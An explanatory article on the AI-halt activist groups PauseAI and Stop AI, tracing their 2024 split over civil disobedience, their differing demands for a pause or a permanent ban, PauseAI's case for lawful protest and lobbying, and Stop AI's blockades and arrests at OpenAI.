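# PauseAI and Stop AI: the split over civil disobedience and arrests

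## The two groups and how they parted

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and holds only legal protests. Stop AI began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI and accepted arrest for it. Stop AI's founders had been active in PauseAI. People on both sides say the split came from a disagreement over breaking the law, but they give different accounts of how it happened. The two groups also ask governments for different things.

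### The worry and the demand for a halt

Both groups campaign against AI companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The worry is that people could not control such a system, and that it could cause human extinction if its goals departed from theirs. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) illustrates this with philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible does so without malice, even where that means eliminating people. Other people worry more about deliberate misuse, such as a government or a terrorist using AI to wage war or spread disease.

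Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. The Wall Street Journal repeated his figure in a July 2026 article on the activists, excerpted on Slashdot, and said fear of extinction often drives them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued to develop AI.

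Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, had published the open letter from which PauseAI took its name. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describe the request as a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. Research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. The halt movement consists of the groups that extended this demand, asking for development of the most powerful AI to stop for much longer than six months, or permanently.

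Most people who shared the worry were incrementalists, who want to reduce the risk from AI step by step, through technical research, regulation and work with governments and companies, without asking for a halt. Morgan calls this the insider approach and notes that its followers, who wanted policymakers to take them seriously, were wary of street campaigning. PauseAI and Stop AI both broke with that caution, but they differ over civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent law-breaking for a political end by people who accept the legal consequences. Standing on the pavement outside an AI company with a placard is usually legal, but chaining the company's doors shut is an offence, and someone who does it as civil disobedience waits there for the police.

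### PauseAI and its branches

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger of AI, and the group first protested publicly outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November, its members demonstrated at Bletchley Park in England, where governments were holding the first international summit on AI safety. By May 2024, the network could stage protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Australia (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*).

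The name PauseAI covers several organisations. PauseAI says that its international body, PauseAI Global, runs the main website and social media accounts, while national groups, which are often separate legal entities, set strategy for their countries. Maxime Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI Global, and Meindertsma chairs its board. Besides Britain, a dozen countries, including Canada and Kenya, have chapters with named leaders. Nearly everyone involved is a volunteer.

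Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled hearing about AI risk for a decade through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety work. She took no active part until the open letter appeared and polls showed wide public support for regulation. The polls mattered to her because incrementalists had long assumed that the public would not follow them. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes both as coming from the traditional AI safety community, and Elmore as increasingly critical of it.

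Elmore has also fallen out with the international body. In 2026 the chief executive of PauseAI Global told supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes the stated reason, that attacks on people's character conflict with a commitment to nonviolence. Many commenters there took this to mean Elmore's public denunciations of people who work at AI companies. Several, including some who disliked her manner, thought the principle was bad because a person's harmful actions are evidence about their character. The rift came about two years after the quarrel with Stop AI's founders and does not concern illegal protest, which both PauseAI Global and PauseAI US forbid. It does make "PauseAI" an awkward name to use in accounts of 2024, because Elmore speaks for PauseAI US and her actions then were not necessarily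 those of the whole network.

PauseAI's funding is modest. PauseAI Global says it ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, the source of the open letter, had become PauseAI's largest single funder by April 2026. PauseAI Global also funds the British branch, but *One year of PauseAI UK* warned that this support would last only until the end of June 2026, with no reserves after that. Neither Goldman nor Morgan names an institutional backer for Stop AI.

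### The joint protest of February 2024

Sam Kirchner, later a founder of Stop AI, first campaigned under the name "No AGI", which Transformer describes as an informal social media hashtag. He also organised protests under that name, including one with Elmore.

On the evening of Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco as staff were going home, and urged the engineers to stop working on advanced AI. They were responding to OpenAI's decision in January to delete its ban on military uses of its technology. Days after that change, news came out that the company had taken on the Pentagon as a client. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quotes the protesters' demand that OpenAI end that relationship and take no military clients. Elmore gave a broader reason for protesting. OpenAI's chief executive,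 Sam Altman, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but when it tried to in November, the dismissal did not last. Now the company had also dropped a written policy. She concluded that companies could not govern themselves and needed outside regulation.

The protest was lawful, and nobody has suggested that Kirchner acted unlawfully that day. PauseAI US has since described itself as the main organiser. The event page, part of which Longterm Wiki preserves, gave Kirchner more prominence than that might suggest. It called him a co-organiser, listed him beside Elmore as a contact and included his own argument against AGI.

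Elmore's branch, PauseAI US, was tiny. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she wrote that she was still "a one woman show" on media communications. She was explaining an error in a protest's description that she had tried hard to correct. It was apparently this protest, since she mentions its "no-military small ask". With so few staff, a decision by the branch's leadership would have been largely hers.

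### Who left whom

Sometime after the February protest, Kirchner and another PauseAI activist, Guido Reichstadter, pressed for civil disobedience. In 2024, Wired reported that protesters against AI were split over how to stop it.

PauseAI US gave its own account of the split in a November 2025 statement, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, beneath WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. The statement said Stop AI was founded because "PauseAI leadership did not allow" the two men to take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstructing people as they left. PauseAI US added that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

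Reichstadter had used such methods long before he took up AI. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion, and said in a video he recorded there that "civil resistance works". He had therefore settled his view of tactics before PauseAI existed, and he still held it when he joined the organisation, whose rules excluded such methods.

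An undated draft of a PauseAI web page names him as leader of its Mass Mobilization team, which helped people start local groups and ran the meetings where organisers compared notes. The post was in the international network, and the page lists it with Meindertsma's and Fournes's. The team is missing from what appears to be a later draft, but this is weak evidence about when he left, because that draft doesn't name any team leaders.

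"I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, who attributes the expulsion to the founders' push for illegal protest.

The closest source to the founders' own account is Morgan's interview with Reichstadter. He said he met Kirchner through PauseAI, and the two bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024, and they formed a new group. His account mentions no expulsion and reads as though they left to do what PauseAI would not, but Morgan does not report that he denied being expelled. Kirchner's side of the story is absent. Stop AI expelled him in November 2025 after he allegedly assaulted a colleague. He then disappeared, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing.

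Both sides agree that they split because PauseAI barred illegal protest and Stop AI's founders wanted it. Their accounts leave open whether the men resigned, drifted away or were already planning their own group when Elmore acted. It is also unclear what she could have expelled them from. Kirchner campaigned under a separate group name, and PauseAI US's 2025 statement describes him as an outside partner with whom it "collaborated" on one protest, which is hard to reconcile with expelling him. He may have been both a partner and a PauseAI volunteer, since Goldman writes that both men had been involved in PauseAI. Reichstadter's post was on the international network's Mass Mobilization team, while Elmore ran only the American branch. She could have excluded him from PauseAI US on her own authority, but removing him from the team would presumably have required a decision by Meindertsma's network,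 and no account of one has come to light.

Most likely, the accounts describe different moments of the same quarrel. On this reading, the leadership refused permission, the two men would not drop the idea, and Elmore removed them from her branch while they were turning to their own project. This is a reconstruction, though it fits everything both sides have said. Elmore made her remark in April 2026, two years after the events and days after an attack on Altman's home had led reporters to ask her about extremists. She had good reason then to stress how firmly she had dealt with the two men. Reichstadter, who was recruiting for civil disobedience when Morgan met him, had as much reason to remember leaving by choice rather than being dismissed.

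### Stop AI takes shape

The new group was active by the autumn of 2024. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by one of its organisers, announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's office for 21 October, so the group was founded in the eight months after the joint protest. Most accounts name Kirchner and Reichstadter as the founders. Stop AI (2025) lists a third, Derek Allen, in a press release.

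Stop AI's leadership remained unstable. Reichstadter parted from the group in August 2025, though accounts again differ on how. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left amid internal disputes, while the group's later leaders stated in April 2026 that Stop AI had removed both him and Kirchner in 2025. In the autumn of 2025, members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as leader. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders, one of whom, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the group would keep protesting at the headquarters of leading AI companies.

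Some who joined Stop AI had never belonged to PauseAI or the AI safety community. Wynd Kaufmyn, who sits on its leadership council, met the founders at a protest in support of Palestine. She told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from corporations "running the world", and she describes her part in Stop AI as anti-establishment and anti-fascist. She was already familiar with civil disobedience and did not need the risk of extinction to justify it.

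### A pause and a ban

PauseAI asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", as quoted by Transformer, while Stop AI asks for a permanent ban. The question of when the pause would end makes this difference less clear.

Elmore told VentureBeat at the February protest that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause" on the development of AGI "until it's safe". She told The Inside View that this meant a worldwide stop to training that takes significantly more resources than today's most advanced AI. The pause can be temporary, but unlike the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, it has no end date. PauseAI wants it to last until there is proof that the technology is safe and a means of keeping it under democratic control. If nobody ever produced the proof, the pause would never end. A government that adopted either group's policy tomorrow would have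 to stop the same training runs.

The two groups' demands differ on what should happen to AI companies and on whether development could resume if safety research succeeds. Elmore's definition concerns the next generation of models and leaves firms free to sell what they already have. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reproduces a self-description in which Stop AI calls on the US government to shut down OpenAI and any other company building AGI. PauseAI would let development resume once the technology was proven safe. Reichstadter rejected that position in September 2025, on the sixteenth day of a hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike Guido Reichstader Interviewed*, he said Stop AI's founding principle is that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous" ever to build, and he named PauseAI as the group that takes the other view.

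Stop AI has not always called for a ban on the same kind of AI. Its written proposal would ban smarter-than-human AI, which it equates with AGI, while Reichstadter spoke of superintelligence. Morgan reports that the ban should cover both. The difference is large under the definitions used here, because AGI only has to match people.

Kirchner also objected to what he called the psychological threat, that if AGI does everything for everyone, people will lose their work and much of the meaning they draw from it. The event page for the February protest said this applied "even if AGI doesn't kill us". A proof of safety would therefore satisfy Elmore but not Kirchner. He told VentureBeat that researchers should instead look at whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in a computer, because it would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence". Stop AI's proposal lists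 both mass job loss and extinction among the things a ban would prevent.

This disagreement about the goal therefore came before the split. It was already public on 12 February 2024, both on the event page and in what the two organisers told the same reporter, and they protested together anyway. That is the best evidence that tactics caused the split. Reichstadter ran a team for an organisation that wanted only a conditional pause, which suggests that he too could accept the difference for a while, or did not yet think it fundamental. His statement that a permanent ban was Stop AI's founding principle dates from more than a year after the founding. In a 2024 press release that WIRED quotes, a Stop AI organiser played the difference down, arguing that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but that the general public would find neither a pause nor a complete stop to AGI radical.

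Neither demand requires its group's methods. A person can lobby a legislature for a permanent ban or sit down in a doorway for a six-month pause. Elmore and Kirchner could protest side by side while wanting different laws, but they could not belong to the same organisation if one of them chained the doors, because the police, the press and OpenAI would have held PauseAI responsible.

The groups' different demands probably explain why they stayed apart more than why they split. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until AI is proven safe, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the researchers who might supply the proof. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which would leave much less need for those researchers. Transformer describes Stop AI's attitude to the rest of the AI safety world as "extremely adversarial". It reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester took the stage at an effective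 altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer.

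## PauseAI's case for protest within the law

PauseAI needs politicians even more than it needs researchers, because it wants governments to agree to a halt. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two ways to reach a worldwide halt. In one, a few countries negotiate a treaty and others join, as happened with the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In the other, a single supplier stops the industry. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI hopes to bring about one of these outcomes through lobbying, and it uses protests to build the public support that lobbying needs.

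Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, made this argument at length in mid-2026 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it and then does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and her voters don't write to her about AI. A better briefing would not make her act, they argue, but six months of pressure from constituents might. They encountered a real case in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. On this view, a protest shows politicians how many voters care, and it helps if the protesters look like people a politician could safely agree with.

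### The rules for volunteers

According to PauseAI's recruitment page *Join the Operations Team*, new volunteers must read and confirm a volunteer agreement on the join form before they can use the volunteers' channels on Discord, the chat service where PauseAI does much of its organising. An organiser calls them and asks them to join a local group, start one or work on an international team. PauseAI says volunteers who handle other people's personal data also sign a confidentiality agreement.

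People who come to a PauseAI protest accept a separate code of conduct, written as a personal pledge. They promise to obey every applicable law, treat police and bystanders with respect, and report anyone who breaks the code. They also promise to follow police instructions "as long as they do not conflict with my rights or safety". That exception lets a protester question an order but does not permit sitting in a doorway.

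The law still allows a good deal of protest. In Britain, according to the government's guidance *Protests and marches*, the organiser of a march must tell the police in writing six days ahead, but a rally that stays in one place needs no notice. PauseAI can therefore rally outside an AI company's London office as often as its volunteers are willing to come, though police can stop a sit-down protest that blocks traffic or a public walkway.

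PauseAI advises organisers to pick a place that suits the message, such as a company's headquarters or a ministry, and to make one clear demand. It tells them to announce the event about two weeks ahead and again the day before, and to send journalists a press release 24 to 48 hours before it starts. Signs should be legible, preferably orange, and free of swear words, which the media often won't publish. PauseAI also advises photographers to crop their pictures closely to make the place look more crowded. It says even one person with a sign can have a big impact if the media take an interest.

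The pledge treats verbal aggression, physical aggression and provoking others to either as breaches of nonviolence. PauseAI's general code of conduct, which also covers its online spaces, forbids threats, stalking and deliberate intimidation. Neither document mentions property damage. The essay *You can't trust violence* favours counting such damage as violence, but notes that the question is moot for PauseAI because the group rejects all illegal activity.

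PauseAI Global forbids both peaceful but illegal protests, such as some sit-ins, and insults, which are aggressive but usually legal. PauseAI US is stricter about the law than about tone. At PauseCon 2026, its conference in Washington, its leaders told volunteers to "scrupulously follow the law", while Elmore's talk called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by an attendee, notes this dissonance but reports that the lobbying workshop taught polite, professional conversation.

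Volunteers may talk to journalists who turn up at a protest, and PauseAI encourages them to prepare quotes. Local groups pass other regional press requests to their national chapter, and important ones go to PauseAI's communications director. Chapters can write their own material if it doesn't contradict the network's shared values, public positions and messaging guidance. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke, and by mid-2026 PauseAI Global was also taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. PauseAI US is outside this arrangement.

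PauseAI can respond to rule-breaking with an informal conversation, a formal warning, conditions on behaviour, removal from an event, suspension, a permanent ban or referral to the authorities. Complaints go to a safeguarding contact, who can restrict someone's access while investigating. Complaints about that contact or a senior leader should go to an outside adviser, but PauseAI's code still gives the adviser's name as "to be confirmed". Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders in 2024. As far as anyone has reported, they had only proposed illegal protest by then.

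### Moral and strategic reasons

PauseAI rejects violence on moral grounds, whatever its effects. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, it condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). PauseAI wrote in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that such attacks run against its objectives but "more to the point, they are morally wrong". It also said it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, even if they would help.

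That argument does not cover a peaceful blockade, since someone who sits in a doorway hurts nobody and need not insult anyone. PauseAI's appeal to democracy comes closer to ruling one out. The group wants AI under democratic control and says it works towards this through democratic means, including protest and dialogue with citizens, politicians and the industry. Civil disobedience can be an attempt to persuade the majority, though a blockade could also look like a few people imposing their will on it. PauseAI's essay doesn't explain why civil disobedience meant to persuade would be undemocratic. The case for staying legal, as distinct from staying nonviolent, is mainly strategic.

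That strategy depends most on credibility with politicians. Da Rui and Fournes draw on Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens make the concern seem normal, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and change agents organise the public. PauseAI considers itself a change agent, although many people take it for a rebel because it holds protests. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a change agent with a rebel's reputation would lose its credibility and make it harder for ordinary people to voice the same worry.

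Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. Managers who lose money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep their clients, but managers who lose it alone go broke. Politicians have a similar reason to avoid unusual positions, and a large, respectable movement makes a pause seem less unusual. By the same logic, news of arrests could make a pause riskier to support.

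Da Rui and Fournes also use the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of what impresses political leaders: a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Obeying the law probably helps with worthiness and numbers. It does less to show commitment, since a person who risks jail demonstrates more conviction than one who spends less than a minute sending an email through Activoice, PauseAI's lobbying tool.

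Legal protest also suits a group that wants support from both left and right. PauseAI rules out partisan politics to keep AI from becoming another party issue. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that this had happened to climate change in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid it "at all costs". PauseAI also wants people with different worries about AI to campaign together. At the February 2026 London march, Fournes told protesters that their disagreements made their shared demand to slow down more persuasive, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports. Fewer would probably have come if they had expected arrests.

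Safety matters to volunteers, most of whom were new to activism when they joined. Some who attended PauseAI's first conference in 2025 still felt awkward talking to their own families about AI risk. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. Da Rui and Fournes use this to argue for recruiting through friends, but it is also a reason to keep protests legal. PauseAI's newcomers often lack both the connections and the experience, so they are the people a risk of jail would be most likely to keep away.

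PauseAI's last strategic reason for staying within the law is to control its message. It tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss their concerns, and an arrest would give reporters something other than the pause to write about. Da Rui and Fournes list "violent or illegal factions" attaching themselves to PauseAI among the ways the movement could fail. They think the damage would be catastrophic unless PauseAI quickly disowned those factions.

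Two things weaken this last reason. PauseAI's guide for organisers says there is no evidence that protests backfire unless they are violent. If that is right, a peaceful blockade should not backfire either, and the case against one has to depend more on politicians and volunteers than on public opinion. Legal behaviour can also spoil a group's message. One commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought the whole network endorsed Elmore's hostile approach, a complaint that did not involve breaking the law.

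### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's campaign against Google DeepMind in 2025 combined protest with lobbying. PauseAI made the narrow accusation that Google DeepMind had broken the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises to governments about how AI companies would assess and disclose the risks of their models. Google and other AI companies had signed the commitments in 2024.

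The campaign began in June 2025 with a protest outside DeepMind's London office, PauseAI's biggest up to then. PauseAI published its accusation against the company on its website under the title "Google DeepMind's Broken Promises". That month it also trained about 60 volunteers in organising and communication at its first PauseCon. In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed by more than 60 British politicians. TIME, reporting on the letter, established that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

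Politicians could sign the letter without much risk, because asking a company to keep its word does not commit anyone to a worldwide halt. The letter also gave PauseAI UK a reason to approach them again. That December, several MPs who had signed spoke in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches. *One year of PauseAI UK* also says that all MPs received a memo written by the group. A sympathetic commenter asked the group to clarify this claim, among others.

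A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes point out the timing, but that alone does not prove that the letter caused the change. Google may have planned to give access anyway, or officials may have pressed for it in private.

The campaign is stronger evidence that a legal protest group can work with politicians. More than 60 politicians signed PauseAI's letter within about two months of its protest, and fewer would probably have signed if the group's members had chained DeepMind's doors. But nobody has tested that guess, and the signatories asked for much less than a pause.

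PauseAI US has the same volunteers lobby and protest. At PauseCon 2026, they made signs, practised lobbying, met congressional staff and protested in front of the Capitol. De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people. Volunteers asked for a treaty and for public statements about the risk of extinction, and offered support for a bipartisan AI bill as a more moderate step. The attendee who described the event saw little sign that the protest attracted outside attention, but thought it gave participants a shared identity. If that is typical, protests may help lobbying more by keeping volunteers committed enough to continue than by impressing legislators.

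### Is lawful protest too weak?

Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office in 2025. He had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company, and that protesters do that "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". PauseAI's rallies have since grown, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at a November 2026 rally at around 1,000. But a larger one-day rally doesn't address his objection that protesters need to come back every day.

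Trazzi's complaint is more about persistence than legality. PauseAI could rally outside the same office every day without breaking its rules, although volunteers with jobs would struggle to keep it up. PauseAI replies that it aims its protests mostly at governments. Da Rui and Fournes think that AI companies are in a race that only a binding treaty can stop, so annoying one of them would not be enough. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons from the protests against genetically modified crops, partly supports them. It judges that campaigns against AI firms are unlikely to stop development, because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotech firms did. It also notes several cases where public pressure changed decisions at big technology companies. Daily protests might therefore win a promise about testing, the kind of concession PauseAI itself sought from DeepMind, but not slow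 the race.

Other critics doubt that such mild methods fit such an extreme warning. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Pho reported from outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike. A commenter in the discussion of PauseAI US argued that people who hear "these people are going to kill you" followed by a modest proposal will conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the warning.

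Da Rui and Fournes answer the worry about time by arguing that the urgent task is to organise. They expect that a shocking event could bring a surge of public interest and briefly make a pause politically possible, but only if a movement already exists to use it. They don't control when such an event comes, and their plan fails if superintelligence arrives first. Their argument also leaves the doubt about sincerity largely unanswered, since building an organisation looks much the same whether or not its members think they have little time.

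Critics also argue from history. Suffragettes, civil rights campaigners and, more recently, climate activists have used arrests to draw attention to their causes. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a pattern in which researchers and campaigners warn about a profitable technology and get only "a shrug of the shoulders". Demonstrations follow, and when those fail too, activists turn to sit-ins and blockades.

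Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of Britain's abolitionists, who quickly changed the public's mind about slavery despite its deep roots in the economy. They combined popular campaigning with work on legislators, as PauseAI wants to do. But Transformer notes that the ban on the slave trade came twenty years after their committee was founded in 1787, and that slavery itself ended about thirty years after the ban. People who expect AGI soon don't have that long. Abolition also didn't come about by lawful means alone, since tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833.

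PauseAI US argues that a group can make a radical demand without using radical methods. It expects most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable, so that strong regulation looks moderate beside a pause. It tries to do this through the media, local groups and meetings with lawmakers, none of which requires breaking the law.

Da Rui and Fournes concede more to the critics, saying that radical activists also stretch the Overton window and that a movement needs them alongside scientists and policy experts. They can therefore accept that earlier movements won partly by breaking the law and still insist that PauseAI should not. Britain's campaign for women's votes had a similar division, with law-abiding suffragists and militant suffragettes in separate organisations. This is PauseAI's best reply, but it explains only why PauseAI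 itself should stay within the law. The argument also requires politicians to be able to tell the groups apart. Da Rui and Fournes are not confident that they will, and say PauseAI won't ally with anyone whose tactics would undermine its long-term aims.

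## Stop AI's case for blocking doors and accepting arrest

PauseAI's plan could take years, and many in Stop AI doubt there is that much time. Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years before she sat down in front of OpenAI's doors. In November 2025 she told a press conference that she and her co-defendants believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that she then asked her listeners what they would do if they believed it too.

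### The argument

Stop AI has given its reasons in a written proposal, in press releases and in speeches outside OpenAI's offices. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. AI companies may build AGI within a few years, and there is a credible risk that it will kill everyone.
2. The companies' leaders admit the danger and carry on.
3. Governments have failed to act, and lawful campaigning is too slow to make them act in time.
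4. People may therefore obstruct the companies, as long as they do so without violence.
5. Arrests and trials will bring the question to the public, and enough people will join to force a ban.

Stop AI fears extinction because nobody can prove that an AI smarter than people would be safe. It argues in its proposal that no experiment could show that such an AI would stay safe forever, and it points out that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. It puts the burden of proof on the companies and thinks they can never meet it. It also collects forecasts from people in the industry, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who in 2011 gave even odds of AGI by 2028. The group concedes that such forecasts may be wrong but thinks acting too late is much worse than acting too early. It reasons that activists who hurry will have lost little if AGI turns out to be decades away, but if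 they wait and it arrives next year, they will get no second chance, because nobody could switch a superintelligence off.

Stop AI often cites Sam Altman's remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us" as proof that the companies know the danger. In February 2025, Sam Kirchner told the crowd outside OpenAI that a company trying to build something it admits could kill everyone should not exist.

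Stop AI bases its complaint against the government on polls. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI calls the US government tyrannical for leaving people unprotected, though it would rather be on good terms with officials. On this reasoning, obstruction is a form of self-defence. Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat just before he chained OpenAI's front doors. The proposal dismisses the personal consequences of arrest on the ground that a criminal record won't matter if everyone is dead.

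To win its ban, Stop AI wants 3.5% of the population to join peaceful protests. It takes this threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied movements that tried to bring down governments. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. Stop AI intends its blockades to start building toward that number by showing worried people that they can do something.

Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. A commenter there said a full case for barricades would have to show, among other things, why ordinary democratic channels fail and how these particular actions would help. The commenter wrote that Ellen had devoted most of the post to extinction and left readers to work out the value of disruption. Ellen agreed, said he had no time for a proper write-up, and offered examples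 of movements that had won through civil disobedience.

### Models and rules

One of his examples was the Children's March of 1963, in which Black schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, marched against segregation and hundreds went to jail. The other was Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and entrances. Stop AI's proposal credits Just Stop Oil with making Britain stop issuing new oil and gas licences, with the support of far less than 1% of the population. That is generous, because the policy came with a change of government. The Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the July 2024 election, and it is hard to tell how much the roadblocks contributed.

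Stop AI has also learned from Extinction Rebellion, another British climate group. According to Morgan, some Extinction Rebellion members were mentoring Stop AI's organisers by early 2026. Another commenter on LessWrong summarised why Roger Hallam, Extinction Rebellion's co-founder, favours tactics that most people dislike. In Hallam's view, these tactics remind people of the cause, including those who say they support it but hate the methods. They also attract the few people willing to take risks, who are more useful to such a movement than passive sympathisers. He argues that the movement then grows if the authorities ignore it and wins sympathy if they overreact. The commenter disagreed with Hallam on one large point. Hallam sees disruption and gradual reform as opposed, but the commenter thought, like da Rui and Fournes, that a movement needs both.

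In its proposal, Stop AI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does, and Ellen wrote that the group refuses to work with activists who plan otherwise. *You can't trust violence* adds that Stop AI counts property damage as violence. A sit-in follows that rule, and so does chaining a pair of doors shut by their handles, which leaves the doors intact. The protesters had brought the chain that police cut in February 2025.

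The same essay says that members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth's book with Maria Stephan, but that the book's findings may not transfer well because the movements it covers wanted independence or a new regime rather than one change of policy. Stop AI similarly concedes in its proposal that the 3.5% figure is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest. It also admits that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either", but calls it worth trying if the alternative is death.

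### The blockades of 2024 and 2025

Stop AI's core was a small group who once shared a house in West Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had moved there from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami.

On 12 September 2024, they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 3rd Street, in San Francisco's Mission Bay. On 24 September, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. A Stop AI notice about the resulting court case lists both actions and names Kirchner and Reichstadter as the defendants, but doesn't give the number of other participants or arrests. Ellen described the police response in mid-October as "catch and release".

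He announced the next action a week ahead. The group would sit down at the Florida Street gate at noon on Monday 21 October and wait for arrest. After their release, Kirchner and Reichstadter would block the gate again, and they would keep doing so until a court jailed them to await trial. The sit-in went ahead, and the court notice lists it as the third blockade for which the two men faced trial. The notice again gives no figures for participants or arrests.

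Stop AI also held lawful protests and labelled them as such. It put "LEGAL" in the title of a protest at OpenAI on 10 January 2025 and told people that it planned only to hold signs, not block any road or entrance. Eighteen people signed up.

The label "legal protest" was less reliable the next month, when Stop AI used it to invite people to 1455 3rd Street on Saturday 22 February, from two to four in the afternoon. Seventy-five signed up. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that the group also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. Most of those who came could still protest lawfully, but anyone who had read only the invitation would not have expected a chain.

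The protest was also about Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents dispute that ruling, and Stop AI's invitation stated as fact that somebody had killed him. His mother spoke to reporters at the protest, which drew about 35 people, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*.

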